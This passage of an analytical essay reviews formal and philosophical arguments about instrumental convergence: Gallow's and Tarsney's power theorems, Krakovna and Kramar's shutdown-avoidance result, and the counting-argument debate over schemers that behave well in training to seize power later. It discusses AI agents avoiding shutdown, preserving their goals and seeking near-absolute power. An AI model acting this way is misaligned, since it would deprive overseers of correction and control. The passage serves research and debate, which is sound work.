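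The same caution applies to getting rid of people. People might threaten an agent's future choices, but Gallow points out that other thinking agents also force it to make more decisions, so a future without people might contain fewer choices.

### Objections to the draft

Several readers of Gallow's early online draft, *Instrumental Convergence? [Draft]* (2023), objected to the independence assumption because worlds that share most of their features usually appeal to an agent about equally. For example, someone who likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with a million and one. One reader suggested using a Gaussian process instead, which generates random values so that similar worlds get similar values.

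Gallow replied that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of and asked critics to propose a better one. The objection does limited damage to his central result, because the flipping argument requires only that each complete set of desires be as likely as its mirror image. A Gaussian process with the same average everywhere also has that property, so for any two actions, the agent is still as likely to prefer the first as the second.

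If the values of the actions aren't independent, each action is no longer guaranteed a minimum chance of being best. For example, an agent might choose between the low, medium and high settings of a dial, with its satisfaction equally likely to rise or fall steadily as the dial turns up. Medium then beats low half the time and beats high half the time, but it is never the best of the three. With independent values, it would be best at least 25% of the time.

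Similarity between outcomes also weakens the bias toward more choices. If the four later prizes in Take or Wait are so alike that the agent values them equally, waiting is better half the time instead of four-fifths. Thorstad's Dreamland raised the same difficulty, because a large number of states matters little if the agent hardly cares which one it is in.

Another reader thought the central result answered the wrong question. Suppose one plan consists of a million small changes to the world. A second plan, also a million steps long, begins by improving the agent's technology, which makes every later change ten times as big. As Gallow says, the agent is equally likely to prefer either plan to the other. But the best plans for most goals might still all begin by improving technology, and this shared first step is what people mean by instrumental convergence.

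A smaller case shows how this could happen. An agent has ten moves to adjust a dial that starts at 0, and each move shifts it by up to one notch. If the agent spends its first move fetching a tool, each of the other nine can shift the dial by up to ten notches. Suppose the agent only wants the dial as close as possible to a favorite position, which is equally likely to be anywhere from −90 to 90. About 89% of those positions are more than ten notches from the start, and an agent whose favorite is one of them does best to fetch the tool.

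The same reader had earlier suggested that most agents would begin by gaining technology and resources. Gallow had replied that an early step that opens up more choices belongs to more plans, which favors it, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against it. He didn't know which bias was stronger. To remove both, the reader proposed a world with no uncertainty in which every step offers the same number of actions. The reader thought the technology would still help there, although this depended somewhat on how one set up the desires.

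The objection about shared first steps depends entirely on the objection about similar worlds. If the agent gives every complete history its own unrelated value, the technology has no advantage, because each possible first step begins the same number of histories. The advantage appears when the agent cares about where the world ends up and different routes can lead to results it values alike. Together, the two objections show that Gallow's assumptions remove much of what makes tools useful in ordinary life.

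### Does a rational agent have to keep its goals?

Goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that does best under Gallow's assumptions, has drawn a separate objection. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, but not to preserve those goals. They claim that an agent that changes its goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has. Suppose an agent stops wanting paperclips and starts wanting staples. It then makes no paperclips, but this isn't a failure to pursue its goal. Whether staples are worth wanting is a question about choosing ends, and Bostrom's thesis is about means.

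The obvious reply is that an agent decides whether to change its goal while it still has the old one. If a button would make a paperclip-wanting agent want staples instead, and the agent judges the future by its present goal, it can see that pressing the button will lead to fewer paperclips, so it won't press it. Critics who discussed the paper online added that a goal that doesn't guide decisions in this way is hardly a goal.

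Southan answered that the paper denies only that instrumental rationality alone gives us reason to expect an AI to keep its goals. An AI might still keep them for other reasons. This narrow claim is easier to defend but less useful for forecasting. Gallow's agents judge a change of desires by their current desires, and most of them will refuse it whether or not rationality requires them to. The argument matters more for agents that don't plan ahead, or whose goals drift without their deciding to change them.

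### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney asks whether there is a precise sense in which random agents seek power. He assumes that his agents are certain their goals will stay the same, so he doesn't ask about goal preservation. He describes a situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of a fixed number of outcomes. Each strategy for moving through the tree gives the agent a lottery, which is a set of probabilities for the outcomes, such as 50% for the first, 30% for the second and 20% for the third. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

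He assumes less than Gallow does about the agent's goals. He assumes that swapping the values of any two outcomes leaves the probability of a set of goals unchanged, that no range of possible values has zero probability, and that the agent almost certainly doesn't value every outcome equally. He doesn't require values to be independent or to have equally likely mirror images.

Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of convergence, according to how often random agents choose the more powerful of two positions. Convergence is weak if they are at least as likely to choose it as the other, strict if they are more likely to choose it, and absolute if they choose it with probability 1. In each case this has to hold for every distribution of goals that meets his conditions. "More powerful" can mean four things:

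| Kind of power | What the more powerful position offers | How strongly random agents converge on it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery that the other position offers, and more | Strictly |
| Interiority | All the other position's lotteries, with room to adjust each of them slightly in any direction | Absolutely |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after someone relabels the outcomes | Only weakly |
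| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after someone relabels the outcomes | Strictly |

Inclusion gives strict convergence because the agent can choose any lottery available in the other position, and for some goals the extra lotteries are better. Interiority gives absolute convergence because the agent can always move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

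Relabeling weakens these results. Suppose an agent can influence whether a city paints a bridge red, green or blue. The first option gives red a chance of 1/2, green 1/3 and blue 1/6. The second lets the agent choose between two lotteries, with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels "red" and "green" turns the first option's only lottery into one of the two in the second option, so the second option gives more power in the sense of permuted inclusion. But an agent that prefers red to green should take the first option, and one that prefers green to red should take the second. A random agent is therefore equally likely to take either, because the extra lottery helps only agents that would have taken the second option without it.

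Tarsney thinks the simplest kinds of power cover several items on the usual lists of instrumental goals. A living agent can choose to do nothing, as a dead one must, so staying alive offers the same lottery as dying and usually others. Free information can't take lotteries away, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money and energy may help with whatever the agent wants, though he admits that this claim requires more idealization.

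Gallow objected that power is trivially useful if an agent can have it without giving anything up. Tarsney replies that his results also have implications for agents that must sacrifice something for power. If one position is better in the sense of interiority, every agent with preferences will accept some small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. This fairly answers the triviality objection, but the acceptable risk could be tiny, and his theorem doesn't determine its size. He concedes that real choices almost always involve giving something up, so inclusion and interiority will rarely, if ever, hold exactly.

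### When two options can't be ranked

Tarsney proves that, under his assumptions, no score for power can cover every situation and ensure that random agents are always at least as likely to choose a higher score as a lower one. Such a score would help forecasters. The proof holds for three or more outcomes, and the painted bridge shows how it works.

The agent now has to choose between a veto and a boost. The veto lets it rule out one color, after which the other two have equal chances. The boost lets it raise one color's chance to 3/5, which leaves 1/5 for each of the others.

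An easily pleased agent dislikes one color and is happy with the other two, valuing the three colors at 0, 1 and 1. It takes the veto, which gives it an expected value of 1. The boost would give it only 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5, because the color it dislikes might still come up. A hard-to-please agent values one color at 1 and the others at 0. The veto would give it an expected value of 1/2 and the boost 3/5, so it takes the boost.

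A random agent will almost certainly take the veto if nearly all agents are easily pleased, and the boost if nearly all are hard to please. Both populations can meet Tarsney's conditions, because every color is equally likely to be the one that stands out and the few remaining agents can have any other goals. So we can't tell from those conditions alone which option the agent is more likely to choose.

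A more sophisticated score doesn't avoid the problem. Tarsney considers one that takes every possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent could give to that set, and averages the results. With the veto, the agent can guarantee that the bridge will be one of any two colors, but with the boost it can make that only 4/5 likely. For any single color, the highest probability is 1/2 with the veto and 3/5 with the boost. Averaged over all eight sets, including the empty set and the set of all three colors, the veto scores about 0.69 and the boost 0.65, even though a population of hard-to-please agents would choose the boost.

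### Nearly absolute power

Absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, largely escapes this limit. An agent with absolute power can always choose its favorite outcome, so it can't do better by its own standards. The easily pleased agent can avoid the color it dislikes, and the hard-to-please agent can get the color it loves.

Nobody has absolute power in reality, but nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected value only slightly. Suppose the agent could give any color a 99% chance, with the remaining 1% split equally between the others. The hard-to-please agent would get 0.99 instead of 3/5. The easily pleased agent would get 0.995, which is more than it gets from the boost but slightly less than the 1 it already gets from the veto. As Tarsney notes, an agent may turn down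 great power if its prospects are already very good or if the downsides of seeking power are too great.

The prediction therefore depends heavily on what the agent could achieve. If future AI systems have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, most of them will be tempted to pursue it, whatever else they want. Tarsney thinks convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what they will do if they live among many rivals, as people do, and if pursuing power is risky and rules out pleasant alternatives such as a quiet private life.

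Even absolute power in this sense needn't reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but are so deferential that any of them could get a different topping just by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. He thinks agents who seek power will then also try, to some extent, to disempower others, but he leaves the formal analysis to future work.

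### Having resources and trying to get them

Nearly absolute power is attractive to have, but an agent may not be able to get it by trying. This difference is important to Sharadin's argument in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Philosophers commonly hold that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Bostrom's argument therefore needs extreme resource acquisition to promote almost any goal, and Sharadin starts by asking what "promote" means.

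On the most natural account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some alternative would. Sharadin argues that the best version of this account compares particular actions, so that doing one thing rather than another promotes a goal. The alternative can't always be doing nothing. If an applicant will get a job only by leaving the hiring committee alone, doing nothing promotes the goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

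Put this way, an alarming claim can turn out to be harmless. Brett has a reason to cook and eat people rather than poison, almost whatever his goals are, because he will achieve little if he poisons himself. That should worry his neighbors only if people and poison are likely to be his only options. Sharadin applies the same reasoning to resources. Acquiring extreme amounts rather than none would promote almost any goal, but agents will rarely face that choice. Acquiring extreme rather than moderate amounts would be dangerous, but many goals don't call for it. For example, a million dollars is no more useful than one dollar to someone who wants a stick of gum.

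Sharadin also considers another account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. This account supports Bostrom's claim even less. For example, if someone who already has a million dollars gets one more, the world doesn't match the goal of buying gum any better. Sharadin concludes that neither account supports the claim that extreme acquisition promotes almost any goal.

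The goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible is a harder case for him, because more computers would always help. He answers that having vast resources is different from trying to get them. An attempt to get vast resources is more difficult than a modest one, and failure could be more devastating.

This is a good objection to inferring the pursuit claim from the usefulness claim, but it doesn't show that agents will settle for moderate amounts, since an agent might reasonably expect an ambitious attempt to succeed. Gallow and Tarsney also both meet the demand to name the alternatives, because they give their agents a specific set of options. In Tarsney's trees, the risk of a failed attempt appears as a chance event on the way to the more powerful position. With that risk included, the attempt may no longer rank above the safer option.

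### Where the two verdicts part

Gallow and Tarsney agree on the mathematics, and both find that agents with random desires lean toward options that leave more choices open. They differ mainly over what counts as the same outcome, which goals are likely, and how much an argument for convergence has to show.

The first and deepest difference is that Gallow includes the agent's own choices in his worlds, so two actions never share a result. Tarsney lets different routes lead to the same outcome, as when he treats being alive and idle as equivalent to being dead. In Gallow's setup, one action can never offer all the lotteries of another, so Tarsney's inclusion and interiority never apply, and only the kinds of power that allow relabeling are left.

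Suppose an agent can switch itself off, or stay on and then either idle or work. If it values the three outcomes independently and each is equally likely to be its favorite, it switches off a third of the time and stays on two-thirds of the time. If it instead values idling and being off equally, switching off is never better than staying on. Half of these agents prefer work and stay on. The other half are indifferent between switching off and staying on to idle, and if they decide by coin toss, 75% of agents stay on in total.

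67% of agents stay on under the first assumption and 75% under the second. More importantly, a third of the agents want to be off under the first assumption, and none do under the second. Which assumption is better depends on whether an AI system cares about how a result comes about or only about the result. Tarsney allows that an agent might dislike power-seeking in itself, which would rule out absolute convergence. He suggests that weaker forms might survive, since someone who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect it to dislike power-seeking than to like it.

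The second difference is that Gallow's mirror-image assumption about goals rules out a population made up mostly of easily pleased agents, because flipping an easily pleased agent's values produces a hard-to-please one. In the bridge example, let the agent's best color be worth 1, its worst 0 and the middle one m. The veto is worth (1 + m)/2 and the boost (3 + m)/5, so the veto is better whenever m is above 1/3. If every agent has an equally likely mirror image, m is as likely to be above 1/2 as below it, so random agents are at least as likely to take the veto as the boost. If the three values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the agent takes the veto two-thirds of the time. Part of what Tarsney presents as a limit on prediction therefore comes from how little he assumes.

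His weaker assumptions don't fully answer the objection about similar worlds either. He drops independence but still assumes that swapping the values of any two outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged. That rules out knowing in advance that an agent will value red and pink about equally but may value blue differently. His results for inclusion and interiority avoid this problem because they don't use the swapping assumption, but they require different actions to share outcomes.

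Gallow and Tarsney also hold the thesis to different standards. Gallow asks whether convergence makes catastrophe the default outcome, and he repeatedly points out that an action can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Tarsney aims to defend only one premise of the argument for catastrophe, and he adds that a 50% chance of power-seeking tendencies in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Someone could accept every theorem in both papers and agree with both judgments.

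Neither philosopher argues that training picks goals at random. Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on whether future systems will have desires and, if so, which ones. Tarsney says that actual systems might predictably have values that make them reluctant to seek power. One reader of Gallow's draft went further and argued that talk of "most goals" is arbitrary unless the probabilities come from the training procedure that developers actually use.

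## Goals that fit the training data, and whether counting them is fair

Training rules out some goals, because an agent that had them would have behaved differently. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, researchers at the AI company DeepMind, therefore counted only the goals that fit what an agent did in training. They proved that, under certain assumptions, most of those goals would still lead the agent to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

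### What training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar call these goals the training-compatible goal set. It contains every reward function under which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. A reward function belongs to the set if, in every state the agent visited in training, the action the agent learned to take has the highest expected reward. States the agent never visited don't affect whether a reward function belongs.

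In CoinRun, for example, the set includes reward functions for reaching the coin and others for reaching the end of the level. It also includes much odder ones, such as a function that rewards reaching the coin in every training level and standing still at the start in all other levels. The definition allows this because it doesn't require a goal to treat similar situations alike.

Suppose developers train a robot to deliver mail in one office and then move it to an unfamiliar building, where it can enter any of nine rooms or switch itself off. The robot never encountered these ten states in training, so the rewards its goal assigns to them don't affect whether delivering the mail was best in the office. We can therefore rearrange those ten rewards in any order and still have a goal that fits the training data.

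This step can fail if the office had a door to the new building that the robot never opened. A goal that put an enormous reward behind that door would no longer fit the robot's behavior, because under that goal the robot should have opened the door instead of delivering the mail. Krakovna and Kramar's argument accounts only for the rewards the agent received in training, so it is safest when the agent could not reach the new states from the old ones.

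### One swap for each room

The proof relies on Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about retargetable procedures, so it needs swaps that turn a goal favoring shutdown into one opposing shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. In their model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other reward repeatedly.

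To compare the two, they add up the agent's expected visits to a state, with later visits counting for less. For a robot that enters a room at the next step and stays there, the total is

V = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9, V is 10. Suppose switching off gives the robot a reward of 50 and the best room gives 3 per step. Staying in the room is worth 3 × 10 = 30, so the robot switches itself off. If we swap the two rewards, staying in the room is worth 50 × 10 = 500 and switching off is worth 3, so the robot stays on.

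The swap always works if V is greater than 1. The robot prefers shutdown only if the shutdown reward is at least V times the room's reward, so the shutdown reward is the larger of the two. The swap moves the larger reward to the room, where the robot can collect it repeatedly.

Each room provides a different swap, and each swap produces a different goal, because the large reward ends up in a different room each time. With n such rooms, every goal that accepts shutdown has at least n counterparts that avoid it. So at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit avoid shutdown, which is 90% when n is 9.

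How many rooms count depends on the robot's discount factor, γ. If γ is 0.9, a room counts if it takes at most 21 steps longer to reach than the off state, but if γ is 0.5, even one extra step rules it out. As γ approaches 1, every state that the agent can reach and keep revisiting counts.

The true share can be higher than 90%. If the ten rewards are the numbers from 1 to 10 and γ is 0.9, the robot stays on in every shuffling, because even when switching off gets the 10, staying in the room with the 9 gives a discounted total of 90. But this assumes the robot receives the shutdown reward only once. If it received that reward at every step while off, as in Turner and colleagues' model, it would choose whichever state had the 10, and the share would be exactly 90%.

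The prediction depends on training leaving the system's goals open in new situations, which people usually see as an obstacle to prediction. If training had settled the ten rewards, there would be nothing to shuffle. What happened in the office doesn't affect the count. Even if the developers had switched the robot off there a thousand times without any resistance, the theorem would still give at least 90%, as long as being off in the new building counts as a new state. That is a reason for suspicion, because a thousand peaceful shutdowns look like relevant evidence.

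### What the theorem assumes

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask for work on how likely these are to hold. One assumption is that the agent learns a goal. This is weaker than it sounds, because the proof requires only that the agent's behavior be optimal for some reward function, not that the network store one.

The theorem also assumes that no reward is negative. Suppose the robot gets a reward of −2 for every step in any room and −1 once for switching off. With γ at 0.9, staying in a room forever gives a total of −20, so the robot switches off. If we swap the rewards for one room and the off state, staying in that room gives a total of −10 and switching off gives −2, so the robot still switches off. Negative rewards like these are a natural way to describe an agent whose goal is to finish its work and stop, so the theorem leaves out one of the kinds of goal that would make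 a system easy to shut down.

Another assumption is that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it visited in training. Krakovna and Kramar give CoinRun as an example, since every state with the coin in a different place is a new state. But the new levels look almost the same as the old ones, and the agent kept behaving as it had in training. The theorem has no measure of similarity, so it doesn't distinguish a level with a moved coin from a completely unfamiliar environment.

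The most important assumption is that training picks the agent's goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set. Alexander Turner, whose theorems Krakovna and Kramar had extended, objected to this assumption when Krakovna presented the result online. He gave the counterexample of a network trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. Most goals that fit this training have nothing to do with cheese or corners in other mazes, so a random draw would almost never produce a network that pursues either. But in new mazes, the network tended to go to the top right and look for cheese there, much as Turner had predicted.

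Krakovna agreed that the set doesn't generally predict what a network will do in new situations, but maintained that it can still predict power-seeking. She suspected that power would be useful for most of the motives a network might pick up. That may be true, but then the prediction comes from those motives rather than from the count. Turner likewise still expected systems that pursue goals to show instrumental convergence, but he didn't think the theorem gave a valid reason to expect it.

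Krakovna also said that the result was meant for standard reinforcement learning, not language models, although some version of it might hold for fine-tuned ones. Developers often fine-tune a language model with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. The theorem includes no such penalty, so it doesn't directly cover the systems people now worry about most.

### Goals the agent could easily have had

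Thorstad questions whether shuffled goals are relevant. He imagines an agent that values being switched off at 3 and every other state at 2, 1 or 0, so it will switch itself off. Most shufflings of its values would make it stay on, but the agent acts on the values it has. The number of such shufflings matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other sets of values. In that case, developers who trained many such agents would get many that resist shutdown.

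Thorstad doubts that it could, just as he doubts that the decent person who meets an old woman at a crossing could easily have had a criminal's values.

Thorstad aimed this objection at Turner and colleagues, whose model contains no training. Krakovna and Kramar's model includes training and discards the goals that conflict with it. The objection still applies, though, to states that training never reached. If the decent person has never met this woman, then by Krakovna and Kramar's definition any attitude toward robbing her is compatible with a good upbringing. But upbringing gives people attitudes toward kinds of situations, which they apply to new cases.

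A defender could reply that some situations differ in kind from those in training. Developers can't fully rehearse a system's first real chance to escape their control, and someone's good conduct as a junior clerk is only modest evidence of how they would behave as an absolute ruler. This is a fair reason to doubt that attitudes from training will always carry over, but not a reason to think that attitudes drawn at random will replace them when they don't.

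### A network that learned to add

Experience with neural networks gives a more direct test of the uniform draw. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, used that experience to attack a counting argument about schemers, which are AI systems that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had set out the argument in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. According to the argument, a system that behaves well for any other reason needs a fairly specific goal, such as wanting what its developers reward. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, because any of these goals could give it a reason to behave well until it has more power. The argument concludes that there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, so training will probably produce a schemer.

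Scheming makes the set of goals that fit the training data much larger. The CoinRun agent needed a goal that led it through the level to score well, but a system that understands it is in training can score well with almost any goal.

Belrose and Pope answer with a parody of the counting argument. A network that generalizes has to compute something specific on examples it hasn't seen, while a network that only memorizes its training examples can do anything on the others. There are therefore "more" memorizing networks, so by the same reasoning training should almost always produce one.

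They test this on an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems, each with 19,999 possible answers, and the network trained on only 992 of the problems. A function picked at random from all those that get the 992 right would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right on each remaining problem, so it would answer only about 5,000 of them correctly. The count therefore predicts that the network will fail on nearly all new problems, but networks trained this way do learn to add numbers they haven't seen. Larger networks can compute more functions, so the count also predicts that they will generalize worse, but they usually generalize better.

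Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad functions. When Goldstein's team rewarded a network for failing on new examples, it got nearly all of the training examples right and did no better than chance on new ones. Such bad networks lie close to the good ones that ordinary training finds, yet in the case Belrose and Pope show, ordinary training went past them and reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples.

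The parody applies to Krakovna and Kramar's uniform draw. Any answer to an unseen sum is compatible with the 992 training problems, just as any reward in an unseen room is compatible with delivering the mail. We can check the answers to unseen sums, and the uniform draw predicts them very badly.

The success of addition doesn't show that networks will generalize the way people want, though Belrose and Pope suggest something close to this when they say that deep learning strongly favors such generalization. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objected that the tendencies of neural networks have nothing to do with human wishes. The commenter argued that people have become fairly good at guessing how a network will generalize, and when it goes wrong they collect better data and try again. This works for failures that developers can see and survive. The CoinRun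 agent also extended a pattern from its training, but the pattern was running to the end of the level. Addition therefore gives us good reason to expect that training will extend some pattern, but it isn't evidence about whether that pattern will include accepting shutdown.

### Equal chances for what?

Belrose and Pope blame the failure on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome equal probability if we have no reason to favor any of them. The principle works for dice only because manufacturers make them land on each face equally often. Even for a fair die, the principle fails if we count the angles at which the die might come to rest, since it almost never lands on a corner. And if we count only two possibilities, that something happens or that it doesn't, the principle gives every event a 50% chance.

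*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. In this puzzle, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and we draw a straight line across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle, and 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius. Each method treats all the possibilities equally, but the answers differ because "at random" has no single meaning until we know how someone draws the line.

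The mail robot has the same problem. If each of the ten states is equally likely to be its favorite, it avoids shutdown 90% of the time. If the nine rooms are on three floors and the robot cares only about which floor it is on, there are four possibilities and the figure is 75%. If it cares only about being on or off, the figure is 50%. The training-compatible goal set doesn't determine which of these ways of counting to use.

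A commenter on the post replied that the choice hardly matters, because goals friendly to humans make up a tiny share of almost any space unless someone builds in a preference for them. The author answered by comparing training to evolution, which produces legs fairly easily even though hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. The share of possibilities that have a feature is therefore a poor guide to what a process will produce unless we also know how strongly the process selects for that feature. The author still accepts that counts should provide some evidence, though less the further they are from how developers train real systems.

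### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, defended counting in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He thought Belrose and Pope had wrongly counted functions rather than programs. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line, and a computer could either learn the line or memorize the points. Many functions memorize the points and only one is the line, but a great many programs compute that line, because a short program leaves room for padding that does nothing.

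Suppose, for illustration, that every program is 20 binary digits long. If the line takes 5 digits to specify, the other 15 can be anything, so 2^15 = 32,768 programs compute it. If a memorizing function takes 15 digits, only 2^5 = 32 programs compute it. Even if there are 100 such functions, they have only 3,200 programs in total, so 91% of the programs that fit the data compute the line. Counting programs therefore makes simpler functions more likely, and the parody fails.

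Belrose objected that training adjusts the numbers in a neural network of fixed size, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger was happy to count settings of those numbers instead, but said that nobody understands the settings well enough to count them effectively. This defense keeps counting viable as a method, but it doesn't provide a count that anyone can use for goals.

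It also turns the dispute into one about simplicity. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, commented that the two kinds of argument are "two sides of the same coin". He argued that "the goal is helpfulness" is a longer specification than one that leaves the goal to chance, which allows an enormous number of goals. If a system can already scheme, almost any of those goals is compatible with good behavior in training. Byrnes accepted that counting provides negligible evidence if scheming is ruled out for other reasons. His argument also assumes that the network has a separate place for its goal and that training leaves the choice of goal to chance. Belrose and Pope think this is unlikely, because keeping goals separate from the machinery for achieving them is inefficient and training a whole network for its task generally works better.

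Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what it means and how training selects for it. Hubinger measures an algorithm's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write it. Belrose and Pope point out that if "simple" just means having a short description in a language where likely things have short descriptions, then calling a goal simple only repeats that it is likely.

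Even a clear preference for simplicity might not help us predict much about shutdown. Perhaps the simplest way to extend the mail robot's goal is to give all ten new states the same reward. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the robot would then stay on if that reward were above zero, because it could collect the reward at every step instead of once. If being off gave the same reward at every step, the robot would have no reason to prefer either staying on or shutting down. The goal is equally simple in both cases, but the robot's behavior differs because of how we chose to model being off.

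### A weaker form of the argument

Carlsmith doesn't rely on the argument that Belrose and Pope parody, which he calls the strict counting argument. He compares a common mistake in such reasoning to saying that nobody will ever build a working car because most arrangements of car parts don't work, which ignores the effort that goes into finding one that does. If schemers' goals outnumbered all others by 2^100 to 1, but each step of training could halve the number of goals still in contention, a hundred extra steps would be enough to overcome the imbalance. A very large training run may have more than a million steps.

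Those steps help only if training tends to select systems that don't scheme. Scores alone may not create that tendency, because schemers and non-schemers can behave equally well. Carlsmith thinks the extra thinking that scheming requires might be enough of a disadvantage for training to select the alternatives, and he calls this a key source of hope.

He is influenced, however, by what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a system to become a schemer and still do well in training, so without a strong reason to think training will avoid them, we should take the possibility of scheming seriously. He admits that this is unprincipled and gives an analogy. Bob has gone out to eat in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If we don't know his tastes, the ratio is relevant, but it doesn't make a Chinese meal ten times as likely, because Bob may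 just prefer Mexican food.

Belrose and Pope replied that the hazy argument still relies on spreading probability roughly evenly over the possibilities, but is less precise about what they are. They said an equally hazy argument would have led us to take memorization seriously. Carlsmith agreed but didn't see this as a problem, since people who knew nothing about neural networks would have been right to consider memorization a real possibility. He added that if Bob goes golfing in a town full of cinemas, we learn something about how he likes to spend his free time but very little about what he likes to eat.

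That seems right, so critics of the hazy argument need to find a preference in training that both explains why networks generalize and works against scheming. Belrose and Pope suggest that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. They also say that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need. This second suggestion is weaker for a model that can write out its reasoning step by step, because it doesn't have to do all its reasoning in one pass.

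Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising on its own is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of counting doesn't justify so low a figure, because even if counting is uninformative, that only removes a reason to expect scheming and doesn't give us one to rule it out. Such a low figure needs strong evidence about what training favors, and they give only a brief sketch of that evidence, with a promise to say more later.

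### From 90% to 18%

The result for the mail robot depends heavily on drawing goals uniformly. With nine rooms, the count gives a 90% chance that the robot will avoid shutdown. But training might put 80% of the probability on goals under which the robot accepts shutdown, perhaps because shutdowns were routine in the office. If the count applies only to the remaining 20%, the chance of avoidance falls to 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%.

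More rooms would hardly change this. With 999 rooms the count gives 99.9%, but the chance of avoidance rises only to about 20%, and no number of rooms can take it higher. The same reasoning can also make the forecast worse. If training puts the 80% on goals that avoid shutdown, the chance of avoidance is 80% + 18% = 98%. In general,

P(avoids shutdown) = a + c × n/(n + 1)

Here a is the probability that training puts on goals that avoid shutdown, and c is the share of probability left to be assigned by counting goals. Once n is more than a few, the result depends almost entirely on a and c, and the theorem doesn't determine either one.

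A bias in training can bring the figure down to 18% without being extreme. The ten shufflings can be treated as ten goals, one of which leads the AI to accept shutdown. That goal gets the 80% plus a tenth of the remaining 20%, or 82%, and each of the other nine gets 2%. Training therefore favors it over each of the others by 41 to 1. If a training step can halve the number of goals in contention, as in Carlsmith's example, six such steps would be enough.

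But an 18% chance that a system resists shutdown is still high. To get it below 1%, training would have to put about 99% of the probability on goals that accept shutdown. So even someone who rejects the uniform draw needs very good evidence before calling the robot safe.

### Evidence for a different distribution

Developers could look for that evidence by training many copies of the robot from different random starting points and offering each one the chance to switch off in a building none of them has seen. If 100 copies all accept, the true refusal rate is probably below 3%, because a 3% rate would produce 100 acceptances only about 5% of the time. This result would apply only to buildings like the one in the test. It would also be weak evidence if the robots could scheme, since a schemer would accept shutdown whenever it suspected a test. Developers also can't afford to train their largest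 models 100 times.

Developers could also make training more varied, which would rule out more goals. Each time the robot is shut down in a new kind of building, training rules out some goals that would have made it resist shutdown there. A small amount of variety may help a lot, since the CoinRun agent mostly stopped ignoring the coin once researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of training levels. Drawing uniformly from the goals that fit the training data gives no reason to expect this, because a goal could fit every one of those levels and still lead to absurd behavior in the next.

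A theory of how networks learn could supply the probabilities more directly. Turner has proposed asking what share of a network's possible parameter settings produces each kind of behavior, and some evidence suggests that this share is a good guide to which behavior training will produce. The share is much harder to measure for something like an attitude to shutdown than for addition, where everyone agrees on the right answer.

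Developers need to know which pattern the system has learned. If they always switched the mail robot off at the end of its rounds, it may have learned to accept shutdown whenever they ask, or to accept it only once the mail is delivered. Both goals fit its training perfectly. To tell them apart, the developers would have to try switching it off while it still has mail to deliver.

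## Predicting power-seeking from the task instead of the goal

Developers know much more about the tasks they want AI systems to do than about the goals that training will instill. Some writers therefore try to predict power-seeking from the tasks. One argument is that almost any plan for achieving something hard enough is dangerous, whoever makes it. A separate argument is that if gaining resources helps with most training tasks, a system may learn to pursue resources whatever else it wants.

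### Most plans that succeed

Rob Bensinger makes the argument about plans in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). His example task is inventing fast whole-brain emulation, a technology for running a human brain as software. Suppose we draw a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length, and know only that it would succeed at this task. Bensinger thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

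Bensinger says the danger is "in the task itself", for three reasons. First, success at such a hard task usually requires knowledge and technology that could be used to do many other dangerous things. Second, a plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats. Third, people are a resource, because our bodies and food contain useful matter, and a threat, because we might build a rival AI with a different plan. The argument doesn't require the planner to hate people or be aware of itself.

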